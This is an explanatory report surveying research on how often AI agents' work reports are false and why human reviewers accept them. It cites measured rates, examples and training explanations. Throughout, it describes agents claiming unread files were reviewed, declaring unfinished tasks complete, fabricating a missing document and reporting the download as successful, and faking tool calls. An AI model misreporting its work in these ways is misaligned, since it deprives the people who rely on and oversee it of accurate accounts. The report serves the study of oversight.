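# Checking AI-written work reports in organisations

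## What a work report claims and what it means to check one

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools, for example to open files, run commands, work a web browser or change entries in a business system. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) uses much the same definition and excludes programs that only complete code as a developer types. When an agent finishes, it usually hands back a work report, a short written account of what it did and what resulted. Typically, the agent states that it fixed the fault, issued the refund or read every file in the folder. The person who receives the report usually did not watch the work and must decide whether to act on the report by merging the code, making the payment, publishing the text, closing the task or starting another job that builds on this one. Acceptance is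 the decision to act on the report.

### The report, the record and the outcome

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real coding session in which a developer asked an agent to fix a program's database setup because the program kept producing errors about missing tables. The agent added calls to a routine that should have created the tables, and wrote, "This ensures tables exist before the checkpoint and shadow indexers try to query them." (The indexers are parts of the program that read from those tables.) The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent went back to the routine and found the fault only after the developer objected. The routine discarded every piece of SQL, the language programs use to instruct a database, because each piece began with a comment, so the calls the agent had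 added created no tables.

This case involves a report, a work record and an outcome. The report is the agent's text. The work record is the stored trace of the work: the actions taken, the output of each tool, the changed files, the logs and the version history. The outcome is the result the developer wanted from the task, as the developer would experience it, which here was a server that starts and finds its tables. The report matched the record in saying that the agent had added the calls, but not in what it said the calls would achieve. Anyone could have discovered this mismatch by opening the routine. Restarting the server revealed the failure without anyone having to read the code, but it didn't show the cause.

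The plan an agent announces before starting is not part of the work record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the plan, log and final report from each of 2,327 coding sessions, reducing each document to a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. The report's sequence followed the log when the agent had kept to its plan, but resembled the abandoned plan more than the log when the agent had strayed furthest. A report that matches the plan is therefore poor evidence that the agent carried the plan out.

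### Success and accuracy are separate questions

A report can be false when the task succeeded and accurate when it failed. The table gives one example of each combination. The review comment comes from logs that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich coded by hand. The to-do count and the database come from Yang and colleagues. The download is an illustration from *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

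| | Accurate report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| **Task succeeded** | An agent reports that it posted a review comment on a proposed code change. The log contains the command that posted it. | An agent creates four to-do files, then reports that the number of pending items rose from 6 to 14. The true number is 10. |
| **Task failed** | An agent finds that its download tool does not work and reports that it could not fetch the document. | An agent reports that the database tables will now exist. The server restarts with the same errors. |

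In Guo and colleagues' illustration, the dishonest agent finds that the download tool is broken, so it writes the contents of the missing document itself, saves them as a local file and reports that the download succeeded. A user who checked only whether the folder contained a file would not discover the deception.

All four combinations occur in practice. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents control a robot by writing code and can end each attempt with a report and a yes-or-no claim of success. An independent verifier then judges the attempt. In one of three configurations, the robot succeeded in 55 of 75 attempts. The agent correctly claimed success in 54 of these and reported the other as a failure. Of the 20 failed attempts, the agent admitted 14, reported 3 as successes, and made no explicit claim about the other 3.

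*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls an accurate report of failure "honest failure" and found it in 753 of 1,730 failed runs by simulated customer-service agents. Such a report is useful because, although the work remains undone, nobody builds on it by mistake. Admissions of failure also seem fairly safe to believe. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build or improve other agents, compared each final report with the record, separately from judging the task's result. A report about earlier testing was therefore not counted as wrong just because the work failed a hidden test. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a checker with little time should focus on claims of completion.

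### What makes a claim unfaithful

A claim is a single checkable statement in a work report. "I fixed the login fault, all tests pass and the change is live" contains three claims, and each can be true or false independently of the others. A checker who judges the report as a whole may find the first claim true and accept the rest without checking them.

An unfaithful claim is one that the work record contradicts or does not support, whether or not anyone intended to mislead. Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if some evidence in the record counts against it, or if it identifiably goes further than the record can establish. A claim that goes too far in this way may still turn out to be true. They do not call a claim unfaithful merely because the agent ran no test.

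Overclaiming is a narrower term, which Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) use in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* when an agent reports an action, or a level of completion, that its own record contradicts. Their standard example is an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened. If an agent skips files and doesn't mention it, they count that as an omission rather than an overclaim, but they treat both as misleading.

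False success is a claim that a task is complete when the state of the system shows it is not. Advani gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686 to a card, while the airline's database contains no such change. Overclaiming depends on the agent's record, while false success depends on the state of the system, so a report can contain one without the other. An agent has overclaimed if it skips half the files but claims to have read them all, even if it finds the one serious defect and the user gets what they needed. An agent can also list every command it ran accurately and then wrongly conclude that the job is done.

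None of these definitions requires establishing a motive, although Guo and colleagues include concealment in theirs. They use "upward deception" for cases where an agent meets an obstacle, hides its failure and reports or acts as if the task had succeeded. They write the condition as Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g), where g is the user's goal, R the final report, τ the actual course of the work, and Φ the degree of success that each appears to show. The inequality describes the gap between report and record, but concealment is harder to establish from a log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich coded unsupported claims by hand, including "All tests pass" from a session in which the agent had searched the text of the test files but never run them. They think the agent may well have believed such a statement. Someone deciding whether to merge that code doesn't need to know whether it did, because the tests were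 not run in either case.

### Why so much rests on the report

Delegated work can run for hours, and the person who delegated it is usually doing something else. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers who used agents at least weekly, and found that they rarely watched an agent at work. The developers discussed reviewing work afterwards more than any other kind of oversight. Twelve of the 17 worked for one large technology company, so these habits may partly reflect how people work there. The researchers suspect that the developers didn't need to watch because they delegated small tasks and could review the results quickly, a reason that applies less as tasks grow.

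Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, based on logs of 20,574 coding sessions. They studied episodes in which what an agent did or said departed from what the developer wanted. In 91% of the episodes whose resolution appeared in the log, the developer had explicitly objected first. The safety mechanism was the developers' continuous review, which Tang and colleagues doubt will scale to agents that run for long periods in the background.

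Work reports cover little of what an agent did. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the agent took a median of 59 actions and made a median of four claims about them. The average report referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model given only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. A report is meant to be shorter than the log, and omitting an action is not the same as misdescribing it. But readers can't rely on missing detail as a sign of trouble either. Reports on sessions whose code developers later changed or removed were only 1.6 percentage points less complete.

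Who writes a report also matters. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that research on trust in automation has assumed that an engineer designed the operator's display or log. An agent, by contrast, writes the account of its own work. The same problem has long existed when people report to a superior on their own work, and Guo and colleagues borrow that relation when they describe agents as subordinates.

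A work report often has later readers. An agent that resumes a long task in a new session depends on notes about what earlier sessions achieved, and a colleague who takes over reads the report instead of retracing the work. Yang and colleagues, who found at least one unfaithful claim in over a third of the reports they sampled, warn that if a false claim passes the first review, it may never be checked again. The wrong count in their to-do list example had already spread to a file that tracked the project's state, so the agent had to correct it there and then deliver the correction as a further change to the code. Sometimes no person reads the first report, because one agent delegates to others and receives only their summaries. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Opus 5, according to which the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying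 them".

Most of these observations come from programmers, and the studies' data overlap. Yang and colleagues used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers chose to log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used it too, as did Tang and colleagues for part of their sample. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for material from other kinds of computer work and rejected two collections, one of which contained the agents' clicks but nothing they had written. The distinction between report, record and outcome applies just as well to a refund or a robot arm, but how thin the reports are in an insurance office or a hospital is unknown.

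### Three ways to check, and what each can establish

A checker can settle whether the agent did what it reported doing by comparing the report with the work record. Some claims can only be checked this way. A folder looks the same after a careful review as after no review, so "I read every file" leaves no outcome to test. Smyth and colleagues therefore used the record of tool calls. They credited an agent with reading a file if even one line unique to that file appeared in the output of its tools. This standard is so lenient that an agent that fails it cannot have read the file.

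A log of actions gives the least direct support to claims about results, such as "the bug is fixed", and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich observe that readers most need to check these claims. Records also have gaps. Yang and colleagues could not resolve 56 of 395 disputed claims because the surviving material did not establish the state of the work. An agent may also tamper with the record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

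Checking against the outcome means inspecting the result the user wanted, for example by restarting the server, opening the reservation or looking for the refund. It requires no knowledge of how the agent worked, and it can catch a failure even when the agent performed every action it listed. The developer in the database case needed only a restart. However, this check covers only the conditions the checker tries, and it cannot verify claims about how the agent reached the outcome. An agent may reach the right outcome after skipping a required policy check. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who call this "corrupt success" and found breaches of procedure in 27 to 78% of the runs that a customer-service benchmark had scored as successful. When the procedure itself matters, as with an identity check before a payment, the checker also needs the record.

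The remaining option is to ask a second checker, which may be a colleague, a simple statistical classifier or an AI judge, meaning a language model asked to decide whether another system's work or report is correct. A second checker gives the report another look, and an automated one can cover far more reports than people can read. But it adds no evidence unless it opens the record or tests the outcome. In the database case, a reviewer who looked only at the edited lines would have found the new calls where the agent said they were. A checker with access to more material can still misjudge the work. Advani tested AI judges on transcripts of customer-service work, and three of them rated runs that ended in confident language as more complete than runs that ended in an admission of failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the actual outcome.

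## How often AI-written work reports are wrong, and in what ways

### Reports from ordinary coding sessions

The most direct estimate of how often reports are wrong in everyday use comes from Yang and colleagues. They drew 500 sessions at random from the SWE-chat collection and took one complete report from each session that had one, which gave them 467 reports. They excluded 16 that fell outside the study's scope and 16 whose eligibility they could not settle, leaving 435. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the preceding conversation and tool outputs, and a second verified the labels.

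The study found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%). Of those 162, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. A reader who finds one unfaithful claim in a report therefore has good reason to look for another.

Yang and colleagues also tested an automated detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports, and its accuracy scores imply that only about a fifth of those claims were unfaithful. Most of the unfaithful claims must have come from the 57 reports that had three or more each, a fairly small part of the sample.

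The 37% figure is based on SWE-chat, whose developers are early adopters working on public code. A session may leave no log if the developer abandoned its output, so failed work is probably underrepresented. The researchers also kept reports in the total when they could not determine whether some of their claims were true, which lowers the figure further. The figure counts trivial errors alongside serious ones, so it does not measure how many reports would have led someone to a bad decision. In one sampled report, the agent got a count wrong, but the folder comparison the user wanted was still usable. Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of their sample, and nobody has yet repeated the analysis on a company's private code.

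Tang and colleagues instead counted how often developers objected. A language model searched 20,574 sessions for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back, and a second pass discarded almost half of them. Of the 16,118 episodes that remained, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, typically because the agent claimed success, completion or readiness too early. Developers complained more often only about the agent breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) or misreading what they wanted (26.95%). Two human reviewers checked 200 episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

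The 22.58% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't give the share of sessions or reports that were wrong. It represents about 3,640 episodes, which would have affected fewer than 18% of the sessions even if each had occurred in a different one. That is well below the 37% of reports in which Yang and colleagues found a false claim. The samples overlap only in part, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many false claims draw no complaint.

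Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The rate of all misalignment episodes fell over the same period, so the share may have grown without false reports becoming more frequent. The increase was not statistically significant when the researchers analysed code-editor and command-line sessions separately. Command-line sessions had the higher share of false reporting (26.66% against 20.36%) and became more common in the later months, which could account for some of the rise.

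### What the false claims are about

To find clearly false claims to classify, Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 annotations of inaccurate self-reporting in Tang and colleagues' data. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem, which gave them 339 claims they could code. This sample is separate from the 435 reports. The shares below probably underrepresent errors that are hard to notice, because they cover only claims that a user challenged and the agent admitted were false. They add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category.

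Overstated success accounts for 235 of the claims, or 69.3%. In the largest group (110 claims), the agent declared a job complete when an identifiable part was missing. One developer wanted the domain fields on a web page changed to dropdown lists. The agent changed one form, confirmed that the program still built, and reported, "All changes are in place." The page's separate controls for adding and editing entries in a table row still used plain text boxes.

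Another 71 claims described behaviour that failed under some condition the task included. In one case, a developer wanted a tool to list past sessions that a user could restore on a branch, leaving out any that already belonged to the main branch. The agent wrote a filter, the recorded tests passed, and the agent reported that the function "filters out sessions whose IDs are in the main set before displaying results." But if the latest commit contained a checkpoint, an earlier line ended the search before the program had identified the main branch's sessions. The tool then had no list to compare against and switched the filter off. A reader who checked only the code the report described would have found a working filter.

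In the remaining 56 assignments in this category, the agent treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result. In the failed database repair described in the previous section, for example, the agent added calls to create the tables and inferred that the tables would exist. In another assignment, an agent tested a plugin in isolation with a simulated client. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it with the real program.

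In 45 claims (13.3%), the agent misreported an observation, meaning it misstated a quantity, an action or the result of a check. The wrong to-do count described earlier is one example. The agent had created the files it reported and got only the total wrong.

A further 28 claims (8.3%) attributed real work or evidence to the wrong thing. One user wanted a card in the interface to display the reason for an error instead of hiding it in a pop-up. The agent edited a list on the settings page and reported that the reason would now appear in the card, but it had not changed the card's code, which was elsewhere. In other cases, the agent confused two versions of the same thing. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the older version, which was still running.

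The remaining 42 claims (12.4%) were faulty technical explanations. In one case, an audio application produced no sound, and a second agent asked to assess the problem suggested that one component might not be receiving audio from the parts connected to it. In the final report, the first agent stated as fact that the component produced a stream that "doesn't carry audio data", though nothing it had observed isolated that component as the cause. The agent wrote a replacement that compiled, which showed only that the code was valid. The sound later worked when the agent bypassed the whole chain of components, but this still didn't show which of them had been at fault.

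Only 13 of the 339 claims (3.8%) misstated whether or when an action took place, or what it changed. More often, the agent had done real work but drawn too broad a conclusion from it. Comparing a report with a list of the agent's actions would therefore miss many of these errors.

### Claims to have read everything

Developers are unlikely to notice when an agent skips a file, so the complaints in coding logs are probably rarely about false claims of thorough reading. Smyth and colleagues measured these claims in a controlled test called OverclaimBench. It has five tasks: a security audit of a billing service, a review of an infrastructure configuration, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and the planning of a software team's work from a backlog of 519 documents. The researchers planted one to four serious defects in each task's files.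 Each set of files was small enough for the main commercial models to take in at once, so lack of space could not explain an unread file. The instructions asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, leaving 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unread. It explicitly and falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of these incomplete runs, left the gap unmentioned in 213, and admitted it in 152. Counting both false claims and omissions, the reports were misleading in 80.4% of the incomplete runs, or 54.6% of all runs.

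In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Other misleading reports would be hard to fault on their wording alone. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had not opened 85 of them. The most common kind of misleading report varied by model. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in 9.8% of its incomplete runs and left the gap unmentioned in 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned but falsely claimed a complete review in 59.0% of its incomplete runs, which was also the lowest overall rate of misleading reports. GPT-5.6-luna had the highest, at 96.2%.

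The planted defects show what a reader loses by believing such a report.

| Coverage, and what the agent reported | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof task, where defects were hardest to detect. Admitting a gap doesn't improve the review, but the reader then knows that defects may remain in the unread files.

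An agent counted as having opened every file even if it read only one line of each. In 17.8% of the runs that met this standard, it had read less than half of the lines. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had reached them, compared with 1.8% when some or all of the evidence had not. In a separate check, the researchers gave a model one of the defective proofs by itself. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form and then certified that every step was justified. The researchers suggest, as an interpretation, that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking what was on the page.

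Agents can also divide a review among subagents, other agents that each take part of the work and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested whether this helps by running six models on the same five tasks, with subagents required in 600 runs and forbidden in another 600. Requiring subagents raised the average share of files opened from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects found from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but the share of them with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. This increase came from the Claude models, while the share for the GPT models was near 100% in both conditions.

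When agents delegated, misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%, because the agents left fewer gaps. But they were even less likely to report the gaps that remained.

OverclaimBench gives little evidence of how often agents overclaim in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately made the tasks demanding after simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus models, which may have biased the results against Anthropic. A language model classified the reports as explicit claims, omissions or admissions. When it judged each report eight times, it gave the same answer every time for 91.1% of them, and most of the disagreement was over whether a misleading report had made an explicit claim or only failed to mention the gap. The 80% figure therefore depends little on the judge's inconsistency.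 Two of the five tasks involved documents instead of code, and the agents read the smallest share of the lines in those two, so the problem is not limited to programming.

### Reports on work that failed

Guo and colleagues looked at what agents report when a tool breaks or a file is missing. They describe ten runs in detail, two for each of five kinds of task, in areas including medicine, finance, economic reporting and public policy. The logs contain lines such as "Dose found: None" and "No results found!", after which the agent gave a confident answer that no valid source supported. In some runs, when its first plan failed, the agent wrote a synthetic report, then read and analysed it as though it had come from outside.

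The ten runs show what concealment looks like and that it also happens outside software. The researchers selected them as illustrations, so they don't show how often it happens.

Advani studied customer service failures in 9,876 published test runs from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors. In each run, a simulated customer asks an AI agent at an airline, shop or telecoms company for help, and a program then compares the company's database with the state the task required. The agents succeeded in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730.

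Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's closing message for phrases such as "has been processed", which indicated a claim of success, and "I cannot", which indicated an admission of failure. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases whose messages matched both sets of phrases or neither. A manual check of 200 messages, with the ambiguous ones left out, agreed with the automatic labels 91.5% of the time. False successes made up about 36% of all failures, ranging from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. When Advani inspected that model's reasoning on false successes, he found arguments for why the requested action should have worked but no check of whether it had.

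The differences between the three companies were even larger. False success made up 45 to 48% of failures in the airline and shop tasks, where only the agent could change the company's records, but 3% in the telecoms tasks. The simulated telecoms customer could also act on the system and see its state, so could immediately contradict a false claim that the problem was fixed. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because the data contain only one such setting, with 15 false successes. The tasks may also have differed in other ways, since the telecoms agents failed in about 11% of runs, against 22% for the others. Still, the gap is large enough to make it worth testing whether letting customers see the result reduces false success elsewhere.

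Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a test in which agents manage a simulated person's email, payments, music and shopping. The agents ran on much older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder). Each agent wrote "success" or "fail" into a database when it stopped, so the labels did not depend on how it phrased its message. Of the 1,879 failed runs with an entry, agents had recorded 1,425 (75.8%) as "success". Advani left out two agent designs that never recorded a failure. False success was more common among failures on the easiest tasks (88.2%) than on the hardest (70.1%), which counts against the idea that only difficult work needs checking. The overall rate is a poor guide to current models because the tested ones are so old, but the result mainly confirms that false success also appears when it is measured without searching for particular phrases.

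*AgentSWE* covers a smaller sample of longer projects. The nine contradicted reports mentioned earlier make up about 15% of the total, with six of 42 on agents that the AI builders created from scratch and three of 19 on attempts to improve an existing agent. The other 85% did not necessarily describe good work, because low scores on the hidden test cases did not count against a report. The newly created agents averaged 11.2 out of 100 on those cases.

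The benchmark also asked builders to add features to existing agents, and some of the modified agents made false reports themselves. Of the 33 attempts that produced something to test, 13 produced an agent that reported outcomes that its own logs or stored state contradicted. One modified agent, which wrote software documentation, met every formal requirement for a valid run and declared its work complete, but left four of the five required kinds of output empty on every test case. A company that accepts such an agent because of the builder's report may keep receiving false reports from the agent. AI agents helped to label all these cases, and the researchers then reviewed the labels.

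### Why 7%, 37% and 80% do not conflict

Someone who has received a report of success wants to know how likely it is to be false. Neither of the widely differing rates above answers this directly. Advani's 36% describes failures, but the reader doesn't yet know whether the task failed. The relevant group is all the runs in which the agent claimed success, and his counts allow a fair estimate of it:

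616 ÷ (616 + 8,146) = 7.0%

This assumes that the agent claimed success whenever it had succeeded, and leaves out the 361 ambiguous messages. If all 361 had been false claims of success, the figure would be 10.7%. The same calculation gives about 11% for the airline, 12% for the shop and 0.4% for the telecoms company.

The table sets this estimate beside the other main figures.

| Figure | What it counts | Out of what |
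|---|---|---|
| 7% (Advani) | False claims that the task was complete | Claims of success by customer-service agents |
| 15% (*AgentSWE*) | Reports that the record contradicts | Final reports on building or improving agents |
| 23% (Tang and colleagues) | Complaints about false reporting | Episodes in which a developer objected |
| 37% (Yang and colleagues) | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim of any kind | Sampled coding reports |
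| 76% (Advani, older models) | False claims that the task was complete | Failed AppWorld runs with a recorded status |
| 80% (Smyth and colleagues) | Reports that concealed or denied a gap | File reviews that were incomplete |

The 7% and 37% figures differ partly because the researchers counted different things as errors. For the 7%, they checked only one claim per run, that the customer's request had been carried out. For the 37%, they checked every checkable claim in a longer report, so a report on a successful repair still counted as wrong if it gave the wrong number of files. OverclaimBench's 80% is a share of only those runs in which something had already gone wrong. On that basis, the customer service figure would be 36% instead of 7%. As a share of all its runs, OverclaimBench's figure would be 55%.

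The rest of the difference depends on how often the agents succeed. Let p be the share of tasks an agent completes and f the share of its failures that it reports as successes. If it reports every real success as a success, the share of its success reports that are false is

(1 − p)f ÷ [(1 − p)f + p]

The customer-service agents completed 82% of their tasks and reported 36% of their failures as successes, so 7% of their success reports were false. If an agent misreported failures at the same rate but completed only half its tasks, 26% of its success reports would be false. A reader can therefore receive many more false reports when the work is harder, even if the agent is no more likely to report a failure as a success.

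The other tests fit this pattern. The older agents in AppWorld failed most of their tasks, and 71% of the successes they recorded (1,425 of 2,014) were false. In OverclaimBench, agents opened every file in only 366 runs and falsely claimed a complete review 409 times. Even if they also claimed a complete review in all 366 of those runs, more than half of their claims would be false.

None of these percentages can be applied directly to an insurance office or a finance team. To use the formula, such an organisation would need to find out how often its agents finish the kind of work it gives them, and what they report when they don't. An agent with a good record on routine refunds may report much less reliably on unusual ones if it completes a smaller share of them.

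### Possible causes in training

Most researchers who offer an explanation point to how developers train the models. After a model has learned from text, its developer usually trains it further by having it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that score well. The score may come from a person, a program or another model. If the scorer cannot tell finished work from a convincing report of finished work, the training will reward both. Smyth and colleagues add that a report that discloses a gap may score worse than one that claims the work is complete, in which case the training would discourage disclosure. Developers also often give an entire attempt a single score, so training can reinforce a false statement along with the good work around it.

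Smyth and colleagues describe another way false reports could arise, even if training never rewarded one. If the training tasks are so easy that the model always does the work it reports, training gives it no reason to distinguish between doing the work and reporting that it is done. A model that had learned only to report completion would still report accurately on those tasks, but its reports could be false on long or tedious ones, where doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it.

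The closest to direct evidence is OpenAI's account of its model o3, which Smyth and colleagues cite. OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It reported reducing the problem by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The account is somewhat credible because OpenAI, as the developer, has access to training records that outsiders lack, but it is the company's explanation of its own product.

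The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change. In OverclaimBench, they falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs, and their reports were misleading in 93.6% of those runs. The problem persists in OpenAI's models, but these results don't show that the remedy failed, because there is no o3 result on the same tasks, and learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach a model to admit that it stopped early on a feasible one.

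Related research supports parts of the explanation. Smyth and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback can make models better at convincing evaluators without making them correspondingly more correct. Yang and colleagues point to Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge but did not make the predictions more accurate. These findings show that training against a fallible grader can produce empty assurances, but neither concerns an agent's final report on its work.

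Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards favour correct code over honest reporting, because a program can test code more easily than it can check a report. This would fit a trend in their data, where faulty code made up a shrinking share of complaints and false reporting a growing share. The weaknesses of that trend also apply to this explanation, and the researchers could not determine a cause for 48% of the false reporting they found. Guo and colleagues found concealment across different families of models and infer a general pressure to finish the task. Models from different developers may share training methods, but they also share many other features that could explain the concealment.

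Some false claims may simply be mistakes. An agent that confuses the settings list with the card the user meant, or doesn't realise that its passing tests never covered one of the conditions, will report the wrong thing even if its training rewarded only honesty. Because overstated success so often accompanies real work, the logs alone are not enough to distinguish such mistakes from a learned habit of claiming too much.

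Testing the training explanation would require changing the reward and holding the rest constant, which Smyth and colleagues did not attempt. Yang and colleagues propose training models with feedback on individual claims and comparing them with other models under the same task conditions. They would also include reports that hedge too much, because a reward for avoiding false claims could teach a model to leave out real progress. If the grader is an imperfect detector, the model might also learn to write false claims that the detector misses.

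AI developers have begun to track inaccurate work reports by their own models in system cards, the documents that accompany a release and describe its safety testing. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models score "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours OpenAI found in coding work.

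## Why readers accept a plausible report

Most deployed agent systems depend on people to catch bad work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 such systems in 26 domains, which found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. This check fails when a reader accepts a report that is plausible but wrong. Accepting wrong AI output is called overreliance, and one cause is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it.

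Psychologists studied how people rely on automated systems long before AI agents existed. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) draws on that research to distinguish two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow incorrect output, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the system failed to flag it. A work report can cause both. A reader who closes a ticket because the report falsely claims a fix has made a commission error. If the agent skipped half the files and the report leaves that out, a reader who doesn't realise it has made an omission error.

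### Checking costs more than believing

A reader can accept a report in seconds, but checking it can take longer than doing the task by hand. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, so some may have noticed the error and left it. People with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer errors.

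The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave two reasons why checking an agent's code takes a lot of effort. First, they hadn't written the code, so they had to work out how it was organised before they could judge it. One compared this to reading another person's handwriting, and another described how long it took to understand the code before changing something as small as a font size. Second, an agent that fixes one fault may change other parts of the code, so developers felt they had to review everything again after each fix.

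Time pressure, which may come from targets and managers, makes people less likely to check, but they also choose to check less. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the task didn't interest them. Some did this deliberately, while others realised only later that they had done it, for example after discovering that an article the AI had cited did not exist.

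Checking a report still takes effort when the reader has the full record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that works a web browser and displays its plan, every action, summaries and screenshots. In the first study, they ran three tasks at once, which were adding a pizza to an online order, listing the tuna appetisers on a cooking site, and calculating what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, but the result was still wrong in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza order, five of ten at the recipe list and ten of twelve at the aquarium calculation.

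In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. Participants found the record repetitive and hard to return to after looking away. Several doubted the agent's process but did not investigate. One saw that the agent was not using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." The researchers chose tasks on which the agent sometimes failed, so these failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they show that people can miss consequential errors even with the whole record on the screen.

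### A complete and confident account looks correct

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next tested whether shorter summaries would help. Twelve participants, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the agent's answers were correct. The researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text linked to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind was shown with three answers, two of them wrong. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap.

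Six of the 12 participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". Four pointed to the supporting evidence on the screen. A flowchart may encourage readers to accept an answer because the process seems sensible, since it shows the order of the steps, but a sensible order is not evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly.

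For the final study, the researchers built a new interface around the checklist. It linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text, screenshot and website, and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half with Magentic-UI's usual display and half with the new interface. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

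| | Usual display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time taken to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence in all judgements (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants found errors 41 seconds faster with the new interface, but counts derived from the published averages show that they didn't find more of them. The small difference in accuracy came entirely from correct answers, two of which participants had rejected with the usual display. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose by more than a point with the new interface.

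With only 12 participants, these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy and time both include no effect, so a useful improvement in accuracy remains possible and the time saving is uncertain. The interval for confidence in accepted wrong answers only just excludes no effect. The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so the interface showed a requirement as met even when the agent had wrongly recorded it as met.

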